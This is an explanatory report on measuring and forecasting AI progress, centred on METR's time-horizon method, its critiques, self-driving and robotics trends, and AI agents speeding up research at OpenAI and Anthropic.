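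METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, converted those distances into time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* left out versions of FSD with few recorded miles, weighted city and highway miles equally, and assumed speeds of 30 mph in cities and 60 mph on highways. It counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task.

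The last step was to multiply the average time between disengagements by ln 2, or about 0.69. If the risk of disengagement is constant and the average time between disengagements is m, the chance of driving for a time t without one is e^(−t/m), which falls to 50% when t = m × ln 2. For example, a version that averages 100 miles between disengagements, half in cities and half on highways, drives for an average of 150 minutes between them, so its time horizon is about 104 minutes.

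METR found that FSD's time horizon doubled about every 20 months. The time horizon for software tasks had been doubling about every four months since 2024. The table applies both rates to a hypothetical car that starts with one failure every 1,000 miles.

| Miles between failures | Miles without a failure | Doublings from the start | Years at 20 months per doubling | Years at 4 months per doubling |
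|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 3.3 | 5.5 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 99.999% | 6.6 | 11 | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 10 | 17 | 3.3 |

A thousandfold improvement takes about 17 years at the slower rate and just over three at the faster one, but it raises the share of miles without a failure by only a tenth of a percentage point. Someone who saw the car before that improvement could easily mistake it for a nearly finished product.

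METR found no sign that progress on FSD was slowing. On this scale, self-driving shows uneven progress without diminishing returns, at least over calendar time. The 20-month figure is rough. METR acknowledges that people may use the system only where they expect it to work well. A constant habit of this kind would raise every estimate without changing the trend, but if owners trusted newer versions on harder roads, the estimates would understate the improvement. A disengagement is also much less serious than a crash. METR considers it a bigger problem that Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, so the series may be a poor guide to the best self-driving system. Tesla's driverless rides in 2026 are also a poor test of the trend, because the company can choose the streets.

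### Moravec's paradox and Erdil's alternative to extrapolation

In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec and others noticed that computers could match adults at board games and intelligence tests but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. The usual explanation is that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years refining perception and movement, so people do them well without effort. Abstract reasoning is much more recent, and people are probably less efficient at it, so machines can catch up more easily.

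The economics and forecasting researcher Ege Erdil builds on this idea in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025). He argues that extrapolating from current abilities works well for predicting progress on tasks that AI already does with some competence, but poorly for tasks it can barely do. He cites a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng that listed what AI could and could not do. The table did not mention programming, mathematics, answering questions or generating images, all of which were prominent abilities by 2025.

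For tasks that AI cannot yet do, Erdil would ask how hard they are in themselves. The human brain shows how much computing and experience is enough. He estimates that the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, and a person has lived for about a billion seconds by age 30, so 10^24 operations of training should be enough with the right learning algorithm. Developers already have that much compute, and for most tasks they have as much data as a person sees, but they lack an algorithm as good as the brain's. AI should therefore catch up first on tasks where it has the largest advantage in data and the smallest disadvantage in algorithms. It also matters how hard it is to get reward signals, the feedback that tells a model whether an attempt succeeded.

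This approach did well on mathematics and science. An earlier study had treated the need for scientific skill as a sign that a task would be harder for language models to automate. Erdil argued in March 2025 that such tasks should be easier to automate, because evolution had not given people especially efficient methods for doing them. The mathematical results of the following 20 months support him. A straight-line extrapolation from the near-zero scores of the time would not have predicted those results.

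It is much less useful for predicting dates. Erdil assumes that the compute needed to find a good enough algorithm lies somewhere between what the field has already used, perhaps 10^30 operations, and 10^45, an upper limit for evolution's own search. He gives every tenfold step in between the same probability. If the field's total grows 1,000-fold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15 steps, which gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then says the true chance should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. But the result depends heavily on the upper limit. If researchers search more cleverly than evolution did and need at most 10^35 operations, the same calculation gives 60% instead of 20%.

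Moravec's paradox alone is also an unreliable guide to the order in which AI gains abilities. Recognising objects is a skill that evolved long ago, yet neural networks became good at labelling photographs years before language models could do advanced mathematics. Erdil's emphasis on data helps explain this, because researchers had more than a million labelled photographs to train on.

Self-driving car companies have recorded hundreds of millions of miles, far more than any person drives, but very few of those miles contain a flooded road or a police roadblock. Feedback on these situations is scarce, and real crashes are an unacceptable way to get it. Forecasters also can't use an estimate based on the brain to determine how safe a car has to be before regulators and the public accept it. Under Erdil's own rule, extrapolation is preferable for a system that already drives, so the trend in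 failures is a better guide than the brain's computing power.

### Robots on production lines and in homes

If physical skills lag behind in general, robots should show it more clearly than cars. The results from 2026 are mixed.

The best result came from a factory. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026), Google DeepMind reported a trial in which a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The success rate for household tasks was only 12% in Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general-purpose language models by having them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes.

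These percentages come from different robots, tasks and scoring rules, so the differences between them do not measure how much harder one setting is than another. But they are consistent with robots doing better at narrow, repeated tasks than at open-ended ones. On a production line, engineers can control the lighting, the position of parts and the sequence of movements, and they can collect thousands of attempts at the exact job they want done. In a home, everyday objects such as mugs may be in a different place each day.

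Task length may also explain part of the gap, because errors compound in physical tasks too. A robot that got each movement right 96% of the time, and could not correct its mistakes, would finish a chore of 50 movements only 13% of the time. It could therefore be equally skilled at individual movements in a factory and a kitchen, but succeed much less often in the kitchen if the tasks there took more movements.

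Whether 96% is good enough also depends on the consequences of failure. A robot that packs one part a minute would fail about 19 times in an eight-hour shift. If a worker can fix each mistake in a few seconds, the robot may still be worth having. A car that needed help that often would be useless as a taxi. But Waymo's cars already crash less often than human drivers on city streets.

So the evidence for a lag in open-ended household work is stronger than the evidence for a lag in physical skills in general. It does not show how quickly robots are improving, because each result covers only one point in time. In autumn 2025 the best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier was 13%, about the same as the household figure, and within a year it was close to 100%. A similar jump would be harder to achieve through robot practice, because physical attempts are slow. At one attempt a minute, running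 nonstop, a single robot would need 19 years to make ten million attempts. A thousand robots could make them in a week, and a good simulation might be faster still.

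## Task length across domains: METR's time horizons

A success rate means little unless you know how hard the tasks were. A robot that packs 96% of car parts correctly and a model that solves 98% of a set of mathematics problems have similar scores, but the scores don't show which did the harder work. METR tries to address this with time horizons, which rate tasks by how long people take to do them. This puts very different kinds of work on one scale, making it easier to compare how fast AI is improving at them.

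### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. A task in the middle of the range takes 56 minutes. It is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. One of the longest, which takes eight hours, is to make a financial trading simulation run 30 times faster.

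METR timed over 800 attempts at its tasks by professionals with about five years' experience on average. The attempts took 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks for which they had no usable human times.

Each model then attempted each task about eight times. Some tasks give a score rather than a pass or fail, so METR set a threshold at roughly human performance. Finally, the researchers fitted a logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

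p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length for people, h is the model's time horizon and β is the slope, which describes how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds by β. The average slope on METR's suite was roughly 0.6, so a model with a 100-minute horizon and that slope would have these success rates:

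| Task length for a person | Log-odds of success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 1.2 | 77% |
| 50 minutes | 0.6 | 65% |
| 100 minutes | 0 | 50% |
| 200 minutes | −0.6 | 35% |
| 400 minutes | −1.2 | 23% |
| 800 minutes | −1.8 | 14% |

The same formula gives the horizon at other levels of reliability. An 80% chance of success has log-odds of 1.39. Each halving of task length adds 0.6 to the log-odds, so reaching 80% takes 2.3 halvings, which reduces the 100-minute horizon to about 20 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in practice, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At 99% the formula gives about 30 seconds, but METR doesn't publish horizons at that level because measuring them would require many more short tasks.

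A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, which models usually finish much faster. The model's 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and its chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

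This spread in difficulty helps explain why success falls gradually with length. METR mentions Toby Ord's observation that if a task is a chain of steps that must all succeed, the success rate should fall exponentially with length. In that case, a model with a 100-minute horizon would complete only 6% of 400-minute tasks rather than 23%, but its 80% horizon would be 32 minutes rather than 20. A mixture of easy and hard tasks at each length produces a shallower curve than a constant risk of error per minute would.

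Kwa and colleagues found that GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, while o3, released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Over those six years the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. Part of the improvement came from learning to recover from mistakes. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of a sample of 31 failed runs. The reasoning model o1 did so in only two of 32 failed runs, although it gave up too early in 16.

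When the time horizon grows exponentially, the log-odds of success on any given task rise linearly. With a slope of 0.6 and a horizon that doubles every four months, they rise by 1.8 a year. A model series that began with a 23% chance of success on a 400-minute task would reach 65% after one year and 92% after two.

### Nine benchmarks

Software was a likely area for fast progress, so the trend there might not have been typical of other domains. In July 2025 METR applied the method to nine benchmarks, chosen because they had public scores for many models and some way to estimate how long the tasks take people.

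When METR had results for separate tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups, it could estimate both the horizon and the slope. For benchmarks with only an overall score, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce that score. Suppose half the tasks on a benchmark take 10 minutes and half take 160, and a model scores 50%. A horizon of 40 minutes fits, because the formula gives a success rate of 77% on the short tasks and 23% on the long ones.

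The assumed slope matters more when a score is far from the middle. On the same imaginary benchmark, a score of 80% implies a horizon of 320 minutes if the slope is 0.6, but about 200 minutes if it is 1.2. METR ran into this problem with LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems whose true slope is much steeper than 0.6. The shortcut gave o4-mini a much longer horizon than the fuller method did.

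In software, science questions and mathematics contests, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. METR's own suite was in the middle of the group. Horizons for using a computer by clicking and typing in ordinary programs and websites were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at similar rates. Poor tools, rather than poor reasoning, may explain some of that gap. OSWorld is a test of this skill, and the OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR doubted that clicks explained the low scores on WebArena, where models can read a web page's underlying code.

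Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain, even in Tesla's self-driving, with its 20-month doubling time.

The method didn't suit some tasks, and a horizon measured in video length or dollars would have been of very little use to a forecaster. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put the model's horizon at over 1,000 minutes, but a longer video doesn't necessarily make a question about it harder. METR also found that the price of freelance programming jobs did little to predict whether o1 could do them.

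The weakest part of the study was its data on how long tasks take humans. Many of the benchmarks had no human times, so METR had to improvise estimates. For a mathematics contest with 15 questions and a three-hour limit, it assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, then adjusted the times for how often a strong student would get each question right.

Benchmark selection is a more serious problem for generalising from the results. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes it easy to improve models' performance on them through reinforcement learning. Researchers may also choose to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that none of the nine benchmarks measured. The study is good evidence that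 software was not a lone exception, but much weaker evidence about work that is hard to score.

### A lag or a slower rate?

In mid-2025 computer use was far behind software but improving about as fast, while self-driving was improving much more slowly. Those two patterns lead to very different forecasts. A domain can be behind because it started later, or because it is improving more slowly. If its horizon is G times shorter than the leader's, the time it needs to reach the leader's present level is:

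delay = log₂(G) × doubling time

A domain whose time horizon is one-fiftieth of the leader's needs about 5.6 doublings (log₂ 50) to reach the leader's current time horizon. That takes just under two years if each doubling takes four months, and more than nine years if each takes 20 months. The table shows three hypothetical domains, a leader that starts at 100 minutes and two others that start at two minutes.

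| Years from the start | Leader (doubles every 4 months) | Lagging domain (doubles every 4 months) | Slow domain (doubles every 20 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 minutes | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 1 | 13 hours | 16 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 2 | 107 hours | 2 hours | 5 minutes |
| 3 | 853 hours | 17 hours | 7 minutes |

At the start, a forecaster couldn't tell the two weaker domains apart. Three years later, AI can do 17-hour tasks in the lagging domain, and its time horizon there is still one-fiftieth of its horizon in the leading domain. In the slow domain, its horizon is less than 1/7,000 of the leader's.

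METR's figures suggested that computer use was about two years behind other domains but not improving more slowly. METR considered the evidence thin, because it had few domains with short horizons and couldn't say whether such domains would catch up or stagnate. This uncertainty matters a great deal for forecasts of whole jobs, since a job may not be automated until AI can perform the slowest-improving skill it requires. A forecaster therefore needs at least two measurements of a weak skill, taken some time apart, before estimating when it will catch up.

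### Longer tasks and wider intervals

By the end of 2025, models could do so many of METR's tasks that METR needed more long ones. In January 2026 it released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had human completion times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

The table gives METR's time horizons for five models on the new suite. It also gives METR's later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, as reported in Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

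| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

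(METR corrected a statistical mistake in its calculations in March 2026, so the last row is not perfectly comparable with the others.)

Changing the tasks also changed the trend. For models released since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 (interval 107 to 161). For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. The old and new trends use overlapping but not identical sets of models. METR attributes the change to its revised estimates, which fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5, making the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty. For the full period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at about 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models.

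The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR needs tasks that a model fails to put an upper limit on its ability. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so METR could tell that it was better than earlier models but not by how much. In a progress report for February 2026, METR described the suite as nearly saturated. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

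The central estimate of the horizon more than doubled between November and February. The intervals for the two models overlap from 5.3 to 12 hours, so the apparent acceleration could have been partly noise. Even so, in early March Cotra, who had recently joined METR, thought her January forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 was much too low.

METR published a new task suite on 20 November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the suite adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended work. Models were weaker on the open-ended work when it required judgment. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that abilities relevant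 to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post written after the January update, put growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every 3.6 months. It forecast that the slowdown many expected from reinforcement learning would come in 2026 or 2027. The November finding is compatible with that forecast, because growth can slow and still be exponential.

Time horizons, like chess ratings, can grow steadily even if returns to compute are diminishing, because companies added compute and staff and improved their methods between releases.

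### The curve that put the turning point in 2025

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued in February that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max, and fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

horizon = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁ × date + δ₂)))

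The constant γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the speed and timing of the rise. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where the horizon is half the ceiling. The new fit put this point at 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper appeared, whereas Kwa and colleagues had thought that any such point lay far in the future.

The sigmoid fitted the data more closely. Its typical error was about 5 minutes, against 18 for METR's exponential, based on the square roots of the mean squared errors that Ge and colleagues report. But this comparison overstates the sigmoid's advantage, because errors in minutes give almost all the weight to recent models. A curve that gave GPT-4 a horizon of ten minutes instead of five would be wrong by a factor of two, yet would hardly affect the total. METR had fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon, which treats a factor of two the same at any length,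 so the two curves had different targets, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. The difference in fit was also much smaller than the uncertainty in the measurements, since METR's interval for GPT-5.1 Codex Max alone ran from 81 to 411 minutes.

METR's general objection to fitting sigmoids is that the early part of a sigmoid looks just like an exponential. If growth hasn't visibly slowed, small changes in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

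Later models provide a direct check on the simple sigmoid. On the version of the suite that Ge and colleagues used, the leading models released just before and just after the inflection date, o3 and Grok 4, had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes. A simple sigmoid is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so half the ceiling was about 100 minutes and the full ceiling a little over three hours. Opus 4.5, released within days of the last model in their data, was above that, but its interval was wide enough to include three hours. Opus 4.6 is much harder to reconcile with the curve. Its central estimate is nearly four times the ceiling, and even the bottom of its interval, 5.3 hours, is well above it. Part of the difference comes from the change of suite, since the new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. But raising the ceiling by the same proportion brings it only to about 5.2 hours, still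 below Opus 4.6's interval, so the simple sigmoid had failed within weeks of publication.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complex model that multiplies two sigmoids, one for the ability of the base model and one for reasoning. In this model, gains from larger base models were levelling off when reasoning arrived and produced a new burst of growth, so the combined curve kept looking exponential. They estimated that base models had passed their inflection point on 21 November 2024 and that reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026.

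This version made almost the same predictions as METR's exponential until about July 2026, so Opus 4.6's result is not evidence against it. The November results count against it because METR found some abilities still improving exponentially several months after the two curves should have begun to diverge. OpenAI's base models also improved sharply in 2026, when this version predicted they would level off. The new suite is an imperfect test because the trend depends on the estimated lengths of the new tasks.

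Ge and colleagues did say that new breakthroughs could keep growth going and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They said they wanted to show how fragile such forecasts are rather than make a rigorous forecast of their own. Their point about breakthroughs is reasonable, but a forecaster can't tell from the shape of the curve when breakthroughs will stop coming.

### Clean tasks and messy work

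The most common criticism of METR's chart is that the tasks are too artificial. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. He draws partly on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A computer can score every task, which leaves little room for open-ended work or value judgments. No task involves working or competing with other agents. Few tasks penalise mistakes or require the model to use a limited resource sparingly.

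METR accepts most of this. Its guide to the chart says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate jobs, and compares the people METR timed to new hires or freelancers who have never seen the project. When METR tested people on real repairs to its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task rated at two hours by a contractor's time might therefore take a maintainer between 7 and 24 minutes. Models succeeded on these repairs as often as expected from the contractors' times, but less often than expected from the maintainers' times.

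Kwa and colleagues also tested whether realism affects the trend. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the model is working. At a given length, models did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on messy and clean tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messy ones. METR later found that success dropped substantially when it judged the whole result rather than relying on automatic scoring.

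The forecast depends on whether models are a fixed time behind on real work or are improving at it more slowly. If their time horizon on real work were always a tenth of their horizon on METR's tasks, the delay would be a little over a year with a four-month doubling time. That would matter to a company planning next quarter but would make little difference to a ten-year forecast. If models improve more slowly at real work, the gap will keep growing. Naam argues from company data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it is growing. METR's messiness test suggests that it isn't, but even the messy tasks are self-contained and automatically scored, so the test can't resolve the question.

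### Whose time, and which curve?

Witkin's other main complaint is that METR timed the tasks using a very small and biased sample of people. Of the more than 800 attempts, 249 were at tasks of 30 seconds or less. Of the 558 attempts at longer tasks, only 286 succeeded. METR replies that the people it hired were skilled professionals, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. That answers doubts about their competence but doesn't show that they were typical.

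A biased sample distorts the horizons more than it distorts the doubling time. If METR's professionals took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be too long by a factor of two, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and taking failed attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%.

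The reanalysis couldn't rule out an error that affects long tasks more than short ones. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its best people, those tasks would look shorter than they are for an average professional. The reported horizons of recent models would then be too low, and actual growth would be faster than METR reports. If the researchers guessed too high for how long the longest tasks take, growth would be slower than reported. This second possibility is hard to dismiss because the lengths of 26 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 are guesses.

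Fitting a single curve across all task lengths can also distort the estimated horizon. In the original data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of tasks that took people one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was 59 minutes. *How to game the METR plot* attributes this to the model's failure on every task in the next group, which took people two to four hours. Because the logistic curve has to be smooth across the whole range, those failures lowered it at shorter lengths too. The post objects to drawing large conclusions about the future of AI from what amounted to 14 samples.

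METR's own review of how much such choices matter, published in March 2026, found that the logistic curve is very sensitive to results on very easy tasks. If a strong model fails a few trivial tasks, the fitted curve slopes more gently, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. Reasonable alternatives would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to a factor of two. The choice of tasks matters even more, often changing the estimates by a factor of two in either direction, because only about 230 tasks cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours.

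These errors are large for anyone comparing two models released in the same month, but they matter less to long forecasts. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues projected that models would reach a milestone of 167 hours, a month of full-time work, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, models would need 3.8 more doublings to reach it, which would take until mid-2027 at the 131 days per doubling that METR estimated in January. Cutting the starting horizon by 35% delays that date by less than three months, and halving it by a little over four months. Using the original seven-month doubling time instead delays the date by about ten months.

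## Uneven ability within one job: AI research at the AI companies

A researcher at an AI company chooses what to try, writes code, starts and monitors training runs, analyses the results and explains them to colleagues. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released information about how much of this work their models can do. This matters beyond one occupation because faster AI research would change the trend in every other field.

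### What OpenAI's agents finish on their own

OpenAI's researchers hand much of their work to coding agents, models that can write and run programs and keep working for hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, estimates how often these agents completed real research tasks without help.

| Time a person would need | March | October | Gain in percentage points | Gain in log-odds |
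|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 | 1.05 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 | 1.28 |

These figures come from ordinary work, so they avoid the main weakness of benchmarks, but they are less precise. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier study from September, explains how the company made similar estimates. An AI agent classified past work sessions, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably take. OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain, which probably overstates the agents' ability, since they tend to do better on work with a clear outcome. The September study also found that people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

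*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that staff may also have given agents different work as the models improved. The true improvement was larger than the table shows if researchers gave newer agents harder problems, and smaller if they learned to avoid the tasks agents fail.

Success varied far more between kinds of work than between March and October. The next table combines OpenAI's figures with others from the same study, reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* and TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Some rows are broad categories and others are narrow tasks.

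| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 2.4 in log-odds. At the rate agents improved on two-to-four-hour tasks, closing that gap would take about 16 months. Some of the gap may come from task length, if monitoring tasks tend to be shorter. The lowest score is for programming, even though benchmarks show some of the fastest progress there, so "good at code" is too broad a category for forecasting. Even the scores for monitoring a training run and launching one, two parts of the same process, differ by 44 points.

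OpenAI's researchers find the agents useful. The median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at customer prices, up from $1,500 in September. The company also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The staff were answering a hypothetical question, but this estimate is much lower than the growth in usage might suggest.

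### Ideas and judgment

OpenAI's staff said people came up with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Staff working on safety and post-training said people came up with all of them. Some pretraining researchers said they had developed ideas jointly with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. Staff still thought they were better than the agents at choosing promising directions, though one doubted this would last long.

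METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, found a similar split when it studied agents inside AI companies early in the year. According to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026), the agents completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, but they were much weaker when a task required strategic judgment. METR's November update on AI research abilities included two tests of judgment, in which models designed evaluations and scored philosophical arguments. METR's *研究* lists limits in judgment among the update's subjects, but accounts differ on whether any of the models' evaluations were useful.

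An experiment from July suggests that easy checking is not enough by itself. METR compared how much an AI agent and a person must spend to achieve the same improvement, and called the budget at which they break even the expenditure horizon. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, which used a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Over about two years, contestants had cut the training time from 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR estimated that people's work cost about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, a figure it considers very uncertain.

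METR then gave six models up to $10,000 per run to speed up a version that contestants had already optimised heavily. At the human rate, $10,000 should buy a speedup of about 4%. Opus 4.8 managed about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%, while GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress. Estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Agents were good value for small, cheap gains, but their returns fell faster than people's as the budget grew. The contest's maintainer estimated that about 70% of the agents' ideas were usable in principle, but many were unoriginal. Stronger models have come out since, so the dollar figures are probably out of date.

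### How slow tasks hold back fast ones

Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design, gives the effect of speeding up part of a job. If a share f of the original time goes to work that becomes s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f / s)

If 80% of a job becomes ten times faster, the whole job becomes about 3.6 times faster. Even if that 80% took no time at all, the whole job would be only five times faster, because the other 20% would still take as long as before.

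| Share of the job affected | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 20 |

Returns diminish along each row, as agents get faster at the same tasks, but they can increase down a column, as agents take on more of the job. When agents work ten times as fast as people, extending them from 80% of the job to 95% nearly doubles the overall speed-up. A forecaster who tracked only the overall speed-up might see progress stall and then jump when agents learned one last difficult task. When agents do 80% of the job at that speed, the 20% they can't do grows to 71% of the time the job now takes.

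How much time an agent saves at a given success rate depends on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a researcher always tries an agent first, spends a tenth of the usual time checking the result, and does the task by hand if the agent has failed. With a 79% success rate, tasks take an average of 31% of their former time, and with a 25% success rate, they take 85%. If checking takes 30% of the usual time, an agent with a 25% success rate makes the researcher slightly slower than working alone. Slow checking is a concern because OpenAI found that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to fix.

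Amdahl's law assumes that the job keeps the same mix of tasks, but in practice people do more of the tasks that have become faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and engineers used to spend half their time on code, even instant coding could only double the amount of code per person. An eightfold rise therefore means either that the mix has changed or that much of the extra code has little value. Anthropic calls the figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. If code and other work can partly replace each other, a standard economic formula that weights them equally gives about 2.8 times as much research from eight times as much code.

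Running many experiments can also replace some judgment. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, quotes an Anthropic researcher who had seen promising directions emerge simply because people could give Claude ten ideas and see what worked. If each idea has a 10% chance of success, independent of the others, trying ten gives a 65% chance that at least one works. A researcher whose ideas were twice as likely to work, but who could test only one, would have a 20% chance. The advantage disappears if the experiments need more compute than the company has, or if nobody can tell from a small test which idea will work in a large model.

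Companies can also reorganise jobs. Coey argues in *On Jaggedness* that they have a strong incentive to break work into sequences of tasks that AI does reliably, so a list of tasks from today's job descriptions can make automation look further away than it is. Companies can also redirect resources when they hit a bottleneck. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August for security reasons, the computing power allocated to them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers made up for about 85% of the drop by shifting computing power to other models, though the replacement experiments may have been less valuable.

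### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to find out whether all this help speeds up progress at Anthropic. Its staff spent 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing researchers. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

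The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate includes three recent models that Anthropic had not released. METR varied the statistical method, the benchmarks and the choice of models, and almost always got a result close to two.

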